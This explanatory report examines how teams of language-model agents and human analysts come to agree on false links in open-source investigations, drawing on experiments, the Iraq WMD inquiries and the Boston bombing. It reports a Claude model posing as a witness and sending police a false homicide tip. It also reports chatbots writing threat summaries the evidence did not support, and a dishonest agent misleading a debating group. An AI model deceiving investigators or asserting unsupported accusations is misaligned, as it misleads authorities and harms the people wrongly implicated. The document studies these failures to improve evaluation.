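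After five rounds of debate, the majority vote was right on 76.3% of questions, a gain of 4 points. But the share of questions on which at least one agent was right had also fallen to 76.3%, so whenever the majority was wrong, no agent still had the right answer. This would be dangerous for a coordinator, because the dissent that might have revealed an error had disappeared.

The damage rate matters especially to the newspaper, since nearly all of its 19,900 pairs have no link. A vote that is right on 99% of them makes about 199 mistakes. If the analysts debated every pair and changed 1% of the correct verdicts from right to wrong, they would add about 197 more mistakes. Debating only the pairs that someone has flagged would avoid most of this risk.

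Zhao and colleagues also tested whether models respond to the content of an argument. They took correct and incorrect explanations of equal length, removed every mention of the answer, and showed them to models choosing from a fixed set of answers. The correct explanations moved the models further towards the right answer in all four combinations of model and benchmark. This is good evidence that agents do more than count votes, at least on questions whose answers a model can work out.

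Debate did not always improve the final result. On one mathematics benchmark, every group of agents built from OLMo 3 7B did worse after debating, although each group started with a minority of agents who had the right answer to some questions and could have corrected the majority. Zhao and colleagues conclude that debate is not generally better than voting.

A wrong argument can also be persuasive. In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) found that one dishonest agent that argued well cut a debating group's accuracy by 10–40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%.

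Debate can't recover a right answer that no agent proposes, so some systems deliberately create disagreement. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) describes a debate in which two agents must defend opposite answers before a judge. The agents are instructed to favour tests that could overturn a result and quotations that the system can verify. Assigning the sides guarantees that one agent argues against a shared error, but the judge may share that error.

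### Newer models and stated agreement

Newer models may rarely change their answers in a debate. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three agents discuss 50 questions about political and social issues. The groups used GPT-5.6 models, sometimes together with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. The agents' last answers matched their first in 92% to 97% of comparisons.

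How often the agents said they agreed changed much more. Agents told to be friendly reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of their replies, depending on the group, compared with 10% to 19% for agents told to be hostile. A coordinator that judged the evidence by how warmly the analysts agreed would mostly be measuring the effect of their instructions. The questions were matters of opinion, so the experiment can't show whether the agents were right to keep their answers. They might also change their minds more often about facts.

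### When each agent holds a different fact

In all these comparisons, the agents had the same information. The newspaper's analysts read different documents, so a vote can fail even if every analyst reasons well. Suppose all four analysts see the photograph of a board member and a director at the trade fair. One also knows that the fair had 9,000 visitors, another that the photographer lined up strangers for a publicity shot, and a third that the director joined the construction firm only after it had won its contracts. Each analyst might still find the link plausible and vote for it, even though their pooled evidence does not support it.

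Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile. The facts known to every member favour a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by combining facts that different members hold. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) built 65 such tasks for language models.

In one task, four agents choose among three refuges. They all know that West City has well-supplied hotels across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and volunteers beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, and the second knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has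 blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the right choice is North Hill, which the agents can still reach by the driveway.

Across 15 models, groups whose facts were divided among the agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Before the discussion, individual agents were right between 8% and 22% of the time, depending on the model, so a vote then would usually have produced the wrong answer.

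Li and colleagues also compared people with GPT-4.1 on three of the tasks:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion helped both, but neither did nearly as well as it could with all the facts. The models could use a fact once somebody had mentioned it. They failed mainly because they did not consider what facts the others might have, and they settled on an answer using the facts they had in common. Larger groups did worse, and neither a model's size nor its accuracy alone reliably predicted how well its group would do.

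These percentages do not measure how often ordinary teams fail. Li and colleagues designed the shared facts to mislead. They generated most of the tasks automatically, keeping only those that GPT-4.1 usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with only some. In open-source work, the shared facts may well support the right answer. In Li, Tao and colleagues' experiment, dividing documents among agents improved the forecasts, although the agents still shared half of the documents.

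More argument is not enough to correct a shared error. In an earlier version of the hidden-profile study, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 agents instructions ranging from very cooperative to very hostile. Individual agents were right 18% of the time after the most cooperative discussions and 34% after the most hostile ones. But the most hostile groups never reached a correct majority, while moderately cooperative groups did 20% of the time.

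A simple protocol that required agents to exchange information before deciding worked better, raising accuracy substantially across model families. *Consilience* (2026) proposes a more flexible approach, in which a controller decides when to ask for missing evidence, challenge an unsupported claim or end the discussion.

The agents on an open-source team therefore need to exchange some information, because voting alone does not share a fact that only one analyst has read. In the trade fair case, it would help for each analyst to report what it knows about the photograph before any of them says whether the two people are linked.

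## What happens when language models analyse open-source material?

Most of the experiments so far used quiz questions, short stories and puzzles. Few researchers have given language models the kind of material that the newspaper's team would read, and hardly any have counted false links. Palmieri and colleagues found no shared open benchmark in this field, which makes it hard to compare systems' results. Of the 48 studies they examined in most detail, only one measured how often a system's final output contained invented or unsupported statements. The rate was 4% for a system that ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and used a private collection of documents. That figure may not include false links between true statements.

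The format of a test also affects how well a model does. In one study that Palmieri and colleagues review, GPT-4o answered 91% of multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity correctly, while 30 human experts averaged 72%. The same model did much worse on tasks from analysts' daily work.

### Sorting and describing threats

Those tasks come from *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which based them on the work of Microsoft's security analysts. In the first task, a model decides which of 488 articles contain enough about a threat to deserve investigation. Working from short descriptions, GPT-4o accepted 99% of the articles that experts had accepted, but only 36% of its acceptances were right. These rates fit 98 correct acceptances and 175 wrong ones. Given the full articles, it missed none that the experts had accepted, but it wrongly accepted about 227, perhaps because a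 longer text contains more details that could seem relevant. The other three models also accepted far too many articles.

An irrelevant article isn't a false link, but a team that collects 175 of them has more material in which to find coincidences.

The models also had to name the attackers' techniques from a standard catalogue. Analysts rely partly on these techniques to judge whether two attacks have the same author. Only 18% to 35% of the techniques the models named matched the experts' labels. The models were worse at describing who was behind an attack than at explaining how it had happened. On a five-point accuracy scale, o3-mini scored 3.7 for the attacker and 4.6 for the cause, and GPT-4o scored 1.5 and 3.5.

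In one case, a model mistook a string identifying a software version for the fingerprint of a malicious file. An analyst who searched for that string elsewhere could link the attack to people who had merely used the software. Chen and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, individually rather than in teams.

### A forced narrative

Baloyi, Siphambili and colleagues gave eight chatbots a file on the CtrlZ Society, an organisation the researchers had made up. The file included social media posts, a code repository, a news article and the registration record of the group's web address. Their study, *Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs in OSINT Investigations*, appeared in the proceedings of the 2026 European Conference on Cyber Warfare and Security.

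Many of the chatbots inferred that the group might be in Iceland because it had registered its address through a company that Baloyi and colleagues say is based there. This is poor evidence, because such a company's customers can be almost anywhere. When the researchers asked about possible mistakes, all the chatbots conceded that the inference might be wrong, but in a team of agents, a person or another agent would have to ask that question.

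Baloyi and colleagues then tried to lead the chatbots to a false conclusion. When asked whether the group had ties to foreign intelligence services, every chatbot replied that there was no evidence of any. The researchers also said that several analysts considered the group an emerging extremist organisation and asked the chatbots to confirm this, but the chatbots disagreed. Several complied, however, when told to write a short intelligence summary asserting that the group was a credible and imminent threat. Meta's chatbot called it "a credible and increasingly imminent threat to state and corporate digital infrastructure". The chatbots from Mistral, DeepSeek and Google also complied, and the study's table of results adds Grok.

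Baloyi and colleagues call this forced narrative construction. Such a narrative is weak evidence that the chatbots saw a threat, because they were told to assert one and had rejected similar claims when asked for an opinion. The same behaviour could still produce a false report. The newspaper's report writer works from the coordinator's instructions, so if the coordinator asks for a summary of the corrupt network on the procurement board, the writer may describe one even if the evidence does not show that it exists.

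The study used a single fictional case and rated the chatbots "high", "medium" or "low" without counting links. It identifies some chatbots only by brand, and the versions it names, Claude 3 and Qwen 2.5, date from 2024.

### How often does an agent name the wrong person?

Privacy research measures false links more directly. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models can identify the people behind anonymous accounts. The researchers started with 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the identifying details and gave the profiles to an agent with web search. The agent named the right person 226 times and the wrong person 25 times, and declined to answer 86 times.

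So 90% of the names it gave were right. But every profile in this test belonged to somebody whom the agent could in principle find, which is rarely true in an investigation. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the general case:

share of answers that are right = *πt* / (*πt* + *πw* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Here *π* is the share of profiles that have a true match. When there is a match, the agent names the right person at rate *t* and a wrong one at rate *w*. When there is no match, it names somebody at rate *f*.

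For the Hacker News profiles, *t* was 67% and *w* was 7%. With an illustrative *f* of 5%, the share of right answers would fall from 90% when every profile has a match to 56% when one in ten does, and to 12% when one in a hundred does. The newspaper faces the same base-rate problem with its 19,900 pairs.

Lermen and colleagues estimated *f* in a different experiment, in which models matched Reddit users' older comments to their newer ones. They added 5,000 profiles that had no match. They concluded that even if only one profile in 10,000 had a match, a strict enough threshold would let the system find 9% of the matches, with 90% of its answers correct.

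The experiment had too little data to support that conclusion. At this base rate, 90% of the answers can be right only if the system names somebody for fewer than about one in a million unmatched profiles. With 5,000 such profiles, a single error would have ruled this out, so the system must have made none at that threshold. But a system that makes no errors in *n* trials could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which is 0.06% here. At that rate, only about 1.5% of its answers would be right.

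Another result shows that closer checking can prevent many false links. The system matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, either by similarity score alone or by having a model compare the best candidates in detail. With the threshold set so that 99% of the answers were right, the detailed comparison raised the share of users identified from 4% to 45%. All these systems were single agents or fixed sequences of steps, so the results don't show whether a team of agents that discusses its findings would do better.

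### True posts and a false story

True pages can still mislead the team that collects them, especially if somebody has chosen them for that purpose. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated this with posts about six events from 2014 and 2015, including the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. A hostile arranger selected and ordered true posts to suggest a false story. Analyst models then read these posts in a simulated social media feed and gave their conclusions about what had happened.

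Analysts running on eight proprietary models adopted the suggested story in 74% of cases on average, and those running on six open-weight models did so in 71%. Their average confidence was about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The adoption rate fell across successive versions of Anthropic's small Haiku model, from 92% for Claude 3 to 77% for Claude 3.5 and 42% for Claude 4.5. The Claude 4.5 version was also less confident when it was misled. But among three Qwen2.5 models, the rate rose with model size, from 55% to 67% to 72%.

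Hu and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning makes models more vulnerable, but their evidence is limited. Asking two models to reason step by step raised the rate by 3 and 5 percentage points on one event. The percentages are consistent with about 175 answers per model, so these increases could easily be chance. Models trained for reasoning did worse than ordinary models of the same size (79% against 67% at 7 billion parameters), but their training may have differed in other ways.

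For each story, five analysts read the feed independently. Hu and colleagues then tried two ways of reaching a joint decision: a majority vote, and a judging model that could read both the analysts' reports and the original posts. Both methods accepted the false story well over half the time, although the judge did slightly better.

Voting amplifies an error that most analysts make, so it could hardly have helped most of these models. The judge went back to the evidence, but it was the same misleading selection. Its failure is more worrying for the newspaper, whose coordinator would also expect to catch errors by going back to the evidence.

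It is less clear that the analysts found a pattern the evidence did not support. If the arranger left out every post that contradicted the false story, that story may have been the most reasonable reading of what remained. People might have accepted it too, but the main results include no human readers for comparison. Some of the target stories also came from rumours that were unverified at the time, not ones that had turned out to be false.

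The high rates apply when a determined adversary arranges the posts. In one test, a simpler arrangement cut the rate from 77% to 27%, and the main results do not show how often the analysts would have believed the same stories after reading an ordinary feed. Real feeds also contain images and people who argue back. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and many are small. Their training data may have included how some of these well-known events turned out, which would have made the false stories easier to reject than stories about a new event.

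### Machine-written text as a second source

A team can also mislead a later team without anyone intending it. Suppose the newspaper publishes its analysts' note that a board member and a director "may be associates", based on the photograph from the trade fair. A website of automatically generated articles then publishes a reworded copy. A year later, another newspaper's agents search for the two names and find both pages. Because the pages are on different sites and worded differently, the agents count them as two sources, although both rely on the same photograph.

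*Hallucination Cascade* (2026) and *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describe how a false claim can spread between agents that exchange messages directly. When the claim travels through the web, the agents also lose the record of where it came from and who passed it on.

Fabricated text can pass as genuine evidence. Palmieri and colleagues describe an experiment by Ranade and colleagues, who trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on open-source reports about cyber threats and had it write fake ones. Ten professional threat hunters judged the fakes true about as often as the real reports. Software that extracts facts automatically also added the fake claims to a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the links between them. An agent that later consulted the graph would see the fake links but not the text they came from. Ten people are a small sample, but current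 models write far better than GPT-2.

Open-source material contains many errors even without such text. Another study in the survey classified 9% of 1.96 million tweets from 48 open-source intelligence communities as misinformation. Nobody seems to have measured how often machine-written pages have appeared to corroborate claims in real investigations.

Language models can also send false information directly to investigators. *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (Viviani, October 2026) reported that a Claude model had posed as someone with information about an unsolved killing and sent the police a false tip. Anthropic and the police both confirmed this. According to *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026), the police say they did not learn the truth for months. During that time, an investigator could have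 mistaken the tip for a witness's account and used it to support another lead.

### Errors that reached the police

The best-documented recent case of a language model contributing to a false picture of a group of people comes from Birmingham, England. In October 2025, a safety advisory group recommended that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv receive no tickets for a match at Aston Villa, after West Midlands Police told the group it favoured this option. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, examined the force's evidence in a letter to the home secretary, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026).

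A police report dated 24 October described a match between Maccabi and West Ham in November 2023 that never took place. Someone at the force told Cooke's inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The chief constable had told members of parliament that the force had not used AI, but later admitted that Copilot was the source, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*.

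Copilot invented a match, and the police put it in an official report without checking whether it had happened. Some of the report's material had not gone through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing it.

Cooke lists seven other inaccuracies in the report and does not attribute them to AI. Some of them closely resemble the errors a team of agents could make:

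- The report put 5,000 police officers at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders said that they had deployed 1,200 there, and that the figure of 5,000 was for a different match, in Paris.
- It accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into a river. The Dutch police knew of one person who had ended up in a canal, a Maccabi fan whom pro-Palestinian activists had apparently thrown in.
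- It stated as fact that more than 200 of the visiting fans "were linked to" the Israeli army, which Cooke found to be a conflation of several sources. Israel has conscription, so a loose link of this kind could apply to a large share of any group of Israeli fans.

Cooke concluded that the force had overstated the fans' part in the disorder and that confirmation bias had influenced its assessment. The invented match was therefore only a small part of the case against the fans. It also can't explain the group's original advice, which followed an oral briefing on 16 October that contained none of these errors. But the group planned to reconsider its advice afresh, using the written report.

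A later parliamentary inquiry, the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (February 2026), makes it harder to separate Copilot's errors from the force's. *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* (Harris, 2026) reports the committee's finding that Copilot had led the police to use more inaccurate evidence than was previously known, so some of what looked like human exaggeration may have started with the model. The committee also found confirmation bias in how the force had gathered its evidence, according to The JC, a British Jewish newspaper.

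Face recognition is a different technology from language models, but it has caused more direct misidentifications. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) describes a man whom police arrested in 2023 for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away at the time. A search through a large database can easily produce a false match because it makes so many comparisons, just as comparing 19,900 pairs of names produces false links.

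*How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) investigates an AI-assisted wrongful arrest in the Jacksonville area. The AI match should have been only the start of the inquiry, but Payne found that the justice system failed an innocent person at nearly every step.

News reports can show that such errors happen, but not how often, because journalists and inspectors investigate the cases that go wrong and nobody counts the false links that officers discard. Neither the Birmingham case nor the Florida cases involved a team of agents, so they can't show whether a team would have caught the errors.

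### What a direct test would need

A direct test would give the same documents to a single agent and to a team, and include many pairs of people who are known to have no link. To find out which part of teamwork matters, researchers could compare four arrangements:

1. One agent reads everything and reports the links it finds.
2. Five agents each read everything and vote without talking to one another.
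3. Five agents each read everything and discuss it before they decide.
4. Five agents divide the documents among themselves and then discuss them.

The single agent would need as much computing time as the whole team. Otherwise, the team might perform better only because it did more work. The agents should all run on the same model at first, and later tests could use teams that mix models.

It is hard to be certain that two real people have no connection. Inventing people avoids this problem, but their records may be too tidy. Researchers could instead take the files of two old investigations from different countries and decades, change the names and dates, and mix the files together. Almost any link between the two sets of people would then be false. The unlinked pairs should include coincidences such as a shared surname, street or trade fair, because a model will easily reject pairs that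 have nothing in common.

The test would also have to establish how much confidence the evidence supports. Suppose researchers generate the cases themselves, so that 10% of the pairs that share both a street and a trade fair are truly linked. A team that puts the chance of a link at 60% for such pairs is overconfident by 50 percentage points. The instructions would have to state how common links are, because otherwise a team could give a high estimate after making a reasonable but wrong guess about the base rate.

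Comparing rates of rare errors requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-link rates of 1% and 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 unlinked pairs per arrangement, even if the pairs were independent. The newspaper's 200 names provide 19,880 unlinked pairs, but one misleading article could cause errors in hundreds of them. Many separate cases with fewer people would therefore be more informative than one large case.

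A team might also report more false links than a single agent just because it reports links more readily. To check this, researchers would have to adjust the threshold for reporting a link until the team and the single agent found the same share of the real links, and then compare how many false links each reported. If they also recorded each agent's verdict before the discussion, after it, and in the final report, they could see whether a false link began as an error the agents shared, spread because agents copied one another, or was reported with more confidence because the coordinator counted votes.

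## How did human analysts and online crowds come to agree on false patterns?

Nobody seems to have run such a test on agents, but human groups have agreed on false links many times, and governments have investigated a few of these failures in detail. The best documented is the judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate. Most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, that it had biological weapons, and that it probably had up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks in the early 1990s. It found no sign that production of any of the three kinds of weapon had resumed.

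Three official inquiries examined the failures in prewar intelligence on Iraq. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) concluded that most of the estimate's main judgements overstated the evidence or were unsupported by it. In Britain, Lord Butler's committee found "serious flaws" in the intelligence, according to *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* (Stinson, 2004). The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) gives the most detailed account of the analysts' reasoning.

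### Estimates built on earlier estimates

The case for chemical weapons depended heavily on trucks. Satellite pictures showed a distinctive type of tanker truck at Iraqi ammunition depots, and Iraq had used such trucks to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. As the WMD Commission reconstructs it, analysts then reasoned in steps:

1. The trucks showed that the depots were handling chemical weapons.
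2. There was so much truck activity that Iraq must already have distributed the weapons to its forces.
3. To have distributed them, Iraq must have restarted production within the past year.

If each step had an 80% chance of being right when the steps before it were right, the whole chain would have a 51% chance of being right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A reader who saw only the last step and took the others as facts would put the chance at 80%. Iraq could have restarted production even if the trucks were carrying water, but then the trucks would be no evidence of it. Both American inquiries call this error "layering". The same error turns "may know each other" into "associates" in the newspaper's report.

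The first step was wrong. After the war, imagery analysts looked again at one of the most suspicious sites and concluded that the pictures showed ordinary maintenance and logistics.

Even the apparent rise in truck activity may have been a result of increased satellite coverage. The United States more than doubled its coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites in 2001 and 2002, and expanded it further in March 2002, the month analysts began to see more trucks. Some of the analysts did not know that coverage had increased. The newspaper's team could easily make the same mistake, because an agent that runs ten times as many searches on one director will find more coincidences about that director.

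Analysts also treated evidence of one weapons programme as evidence of another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Then reports of mobile biological laboratories arrived, almost entirely from one man, and the analysts reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical weapons too.

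Both governments left out caveats when they presented their judgements to the public. American officials dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the main judgements of an unclassified paper they prepared alongside the secret estimate. The British government's public dossier left out warnings about the limits of the intelligence, RFE/RL (2004) reported, and included a claim that Iraq could deploy some weapons within 45 minutes. The Butler committee thought readers may have believed there was "fuller and firmer intelligence" than there was (quoted in PBS, 2004).

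### One informant, almost a hundred reports

"Curveball" was the codename of an Iraqi chemical engineer who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The foreign service passed on what he said but did not let American officers meet him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) distributed almost 100 reports from him.

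The DIA's officers did not try to find out whether he was honest. They told the WMD Commission that they were only a conduit, and that a source counted as validated if the analysts believed the information. The analysts believed it largely because it matched what they already thought.

Their language became firmer over the next two years:

| Date | What American intelligence officials said about biological weapons |
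|---|---|
| December 2000 | "Credible reporting from a single source suggests" production, but they cannot confirm it |
| October 2001 | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| September 2002 | "We know" that Iraq can produce agents in mobile units |
| October 2002 | Iraq "has" biological weapons ("high confidence") |

By October 2002, three other people had each given one report describing mobile facilities, which seemed to corroborate Curveball's account. But two intelligence services had judged one of the three a fabricator months earlier, and his report came back into use because the DIA had never withdrawn it. Another took back his story in 2003. Travel records later showed that Curveball was not in Iraq at a time when he claimed to have been at a weapons facility, and the CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004.

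Analysts reading several CIA reports usually couldn't tell whether they came from one informant or several. The WMD Commission thought the president's daily briefings made this worse, because a steady run of items on one subject looks like confirmation even when they all come from a single source.

### Tubes that could have been for centrifuges

Iraq was also trying to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies judged that the tubes were for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and this was the main evidence for a revived nuclear programme. The Department of Energy, where the government's nuclear experts worked, thought this use was unlikely.

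All the agencies agreed that the tubes *could* become centrifuges. But evidence supports an explanation only if it is more likely under that explanation than under its rivals, and here the rival explanation, that the tubes were for rockets, was strong. They had exactly the same dimensions and alloy as the tubes in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Department of Energy said they were too narrow and their walls too thick for centrifuges. Iraq also wanted enough tubes for at least 100,000 centrifuges, more than any country seeking a bomb had ever run.

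Suppose, for illustration, that a rocket programme would order tubes like these 90% of the time and a nuclear programme 5% of the time. An analyst who began with odds of 4 to 1 that the tubes were for centrifuges should then have changed sides:

odds that the tubes are for centrifuges: 4 × 0.05 / 0.90 = 0.22 to 1, a probability of 18%

The CIA had a chance to make this comparison when one of its officers suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket on which Iraq had apparently based its own. The agency declined in early September 2002, on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. It also tested how fast the tubes could spin, and did not invite the Department of Energy to the tests. "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove," a CIA analyst told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence.

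The evidence was mixed, though. Iraq had asked for more precise tubes than its rockets seemed to need, which puzzled even the Iraq Survey Group. The group attributed the tight specifications to motives that an analyst in Washington could hardly have guessed: the lead production engineer feared blame for rejected tubes or components, and some engineers wanted to look effective.

Analysts sometimes reinterpreted evidence that did not fit. One informant described a factory that would produce castor oil for making the nerve agent sarin. The analysts knew that castor beans yield a different poison, ricin, and took the report to mean that the factory could make both sarin and ricin.

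### When finding nothing counts as evidence

The analysts had good reason to think Iraq was hiding something. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had hidden a nuclear programme far larger than any intelligence service had suspected, and Iraq went on deceiving inspectors for years.

By 2002, this experience had made the analysts' belief almost impossible to refute. Satellite images from 2001 contradicted Curveball's account, but analysts blamed the discrepancy on Iraqi deception. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no weapons work at a vaccine institute the estimate had named as suspect. Analysts replied that the inspectors were inexperienced and that Iraq was good at hiding things. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that analysts tended to assume informants who denied the weapons existed were lying or ill-informed.

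A skilled deceiver does make an empty search less informative, but it doesn't make it evidence of guilt. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a hidden programme at 80%. An inspection finds nothing 70% of the time if there is a programme and 99% of the time if there isn't:

after one empty inspection: (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.99) = 0.56/0.758, or 74%

after five, if they are independent: 41%

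Real inspections are not independent, since a trick that works once may work again, so the probability would fall by less. But it can rise only if inspectors are *more* likely to find nothing when there is a programme than when there isn't. An agent on the newspaper's team would make the same mistake as the analysts if it found no payment from a construction firm to a board member and concluded that the firm must have paid in cash.

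### Was it groupthink?

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence blamed "group think", a term that the psychologist Irving Janis made famous in the 1970s. Janis studied disastrous decisions by groups of advisers who, according to the Yale Alumni Magazine, had not considered the full range of alternatives and had rejected outside information unless it supported the policy they preferred. The committee saw the same signs in the intelligence agencies, none of which had set up a "red team" or a devil's advocate to challenge the assumption that Iraq had active programmes. When the CIA did ask outside contractors about the tubes, the contractors saw only the CIA's information and finished in a day.

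Robert Jervis, a political scientist who also studied the failure for the government, objects in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that groupthink explains little about it. Janis's theory concerns close-knit groups whose members cling to their unity, but the Iraq estimate came from many agencies, which had argued about the tubes since the spring of 2001. Foreign intelligence services also believed that Iraq had the weapons, though their analysts took no part in the American agencies' discussions.

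Jervis argues that the inferences were not unreasonable, and that at several points they explained the information better than the alternatives that turned out to be true. In his view, better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have led them to a fundamentally different conclusion. He also warns that investigators tend to infer from a wrong answer that the method was faulty. Because inquiries examine only failures, they can't show whether analysts who got things right had the same habits.

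A staff survey gives him some support. In April 2004, 17% of analysts at the CIA's weapons centre, which had done much of the work on Iraq, said that managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones, compared with 23% across the CIA's whole analytical branch. So pressure to conform was apparently no worse where the failure occurred. But the survey came after the war and would have missed dissenters who had already left.

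The evidence on the tubes goes against Jervis's general verdict. The WMD Commission concluded that an even-handed assessment would have pointed to rockets, and the Department of Energy had preferred that explanation before the war. But without the tubes and Curveball, an analyst would still have had Iraq's past use of chemical weapons, its long record of deception and its failure to account for old stocks, which would have supported a statement that Iraq *may* have kept some weapons. The Senate committee thought such a statement would have been reasonable, and the commission did not fault the original hypothesis, only the way it "hardened into a presumption". On the main point, the inquiries and Jervis are closer than the word "groupthink" suggests. Either way, the agencies held the belief with more confidence than their pooled evidence supported, which makes it a case of collective apophenia.

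They differ more on the cause. If the analysts suppressed private doubts, the problem was conformity. If each drew the same natural inference from Iraq's history, the problem was a shared starting error, like the correlated errors of language models. Protecting dissenters helps only in the first case, because in the second there may not be any.

### Pressure from managers and politicians

The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgement, and the analysts all denied that it had. Jervis also rejects the common claim that pressure from the Bush administration explains the mistake. However, the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) compared earlier assessments with the October 2002 estimate and concluded that the change "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

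The analysts' denials do not prove that they were free of influence, since people may sincerely deny an influence they did not notice. One senior officer described a "zeitgeist" in which war seemed inevitable. Department of Energy officials doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges but agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They said they had felt no pressure to agree, but one of them added that the department "did not want to come out before the war" and say that it was not.

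Career pressure is better documented, but mostly for the period after the invasion. In late 2003, an analyst who had investigated Curveball in Iraq argued that Curveball was a fabricator. The analyst's director accused him of "making waves", and the analyst later had to leave the weapons centre. A colleague who wanted to reassess the chemical weapons judgements said that managers had told him to leave too. Cirincione (2005) considers the treatment of the analysts who doubted Curveball the most damning part of the commission's report, and accuses the commission of treating political leaders as passive victims. These removals came too late to explain the 2002 estimate, but they help to explain why the CIA took so long to correct it.

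### Amateur detectives in Boston

On 15 April 2013, two bombs near the finishing line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured hundreds. The FBI asked the public for photographs and videos. Users of the discussion site Reddit, whose careers were not at stake, opened a forum to search the published pictures for the bombers.

They looked for people who carried large bags or did not seem to be watching the race, circled them in photos and invited others to comment. Two of the people whose pictures spread online were young men with bags, one of them 17. On 18 April, the *New York Post* put the two men on its front page, though neither had anything to do with the bombing.

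Carrying a bag was real but very weak evidence that someone was a bomber. Suppose the pictures showed 5,000 people, and 1,000 of them, including both bombers, had bags. Someone with a bag would then be five times as likely to be a bomber as the average person in the pictures, but 998 of the 1,000 people with bags would be innocent.

Later on 18 April, the FBI released images of two suspects, and the crowd began to compare faces. Some users thought one suspect looked like a university student who had been missing for a month. That night, people on Twitter claimed the police had named the student over their radio. No recording of this has come to light, but the claim spread widely, including among journalists, and strangers sent the student's family accusations and abuse. By morning, the police had identified two brothers as the real suspects. Several days later, a university rowing team found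 the student's body in a river. He had probably died before the bombing. Reddit apologised to the family.

The crowd made several of the same mistakes as the Iraq analysts. Users treated a resemblance as confirmation, although thousands of young men would have looked similar in a blurred picture. They found it suspicious that the student was missing. Each person who repeated the claim about the police radio made it look better supported, even though nobody had produced the recording.

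The Reddit crowd had no managers, secret files or government waiting for an answer, so a group can evidently agree on a false link without them. Reddit does have its own rewards, since users vote posts to the top of the page. We also can't tell from one notorious case how often crowds go wrong, especially since crowd searches that end quietly attract no attention.

### The missed links of September 11

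A year before the Iraq estimate, the same agencies had missed a real pattern. The CIA had known since early 2000 that one of the future hijackers of 11 September 2001 held an American visa, and it soon learned that another had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not have the two men put on a watch list until August 2001. The 9/11 Commission complained that agencies had held separate pieces of information that nobody had put together. Its report appeared in July 2004, the same month that the Senate committee criticized analysts of Iraq for imagining links.

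The first failure may have contributed to the second. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought that criticism for not doing enough to "connect the dots" had probably reinforced the analysts' bias on Iraq. CIA officials told the committee that terrorism analysts now felt obliged to reach firmer conclusions, however poor the intelligence was. In one paper on possible links between Iraq and al-Qaida, the agency was deliberately aggressive in connecting the dots, and told readers it had done so.

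The agencies underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before 1991 and then became determined not to do so again. After 2003, reformers promoted structured techniques to get analysts to question their assumptions. The WMD Commission warned that this could also go too far, because too many qualifications can make an analysis equivocal.

After each failure, the agencies responded by changing their threshold for reporting a link. As with the newspaper's detector, this made one kind of error less common and the other more common. An inquiry usually considers only one kind of error, because it starts from a mistake of that kind.

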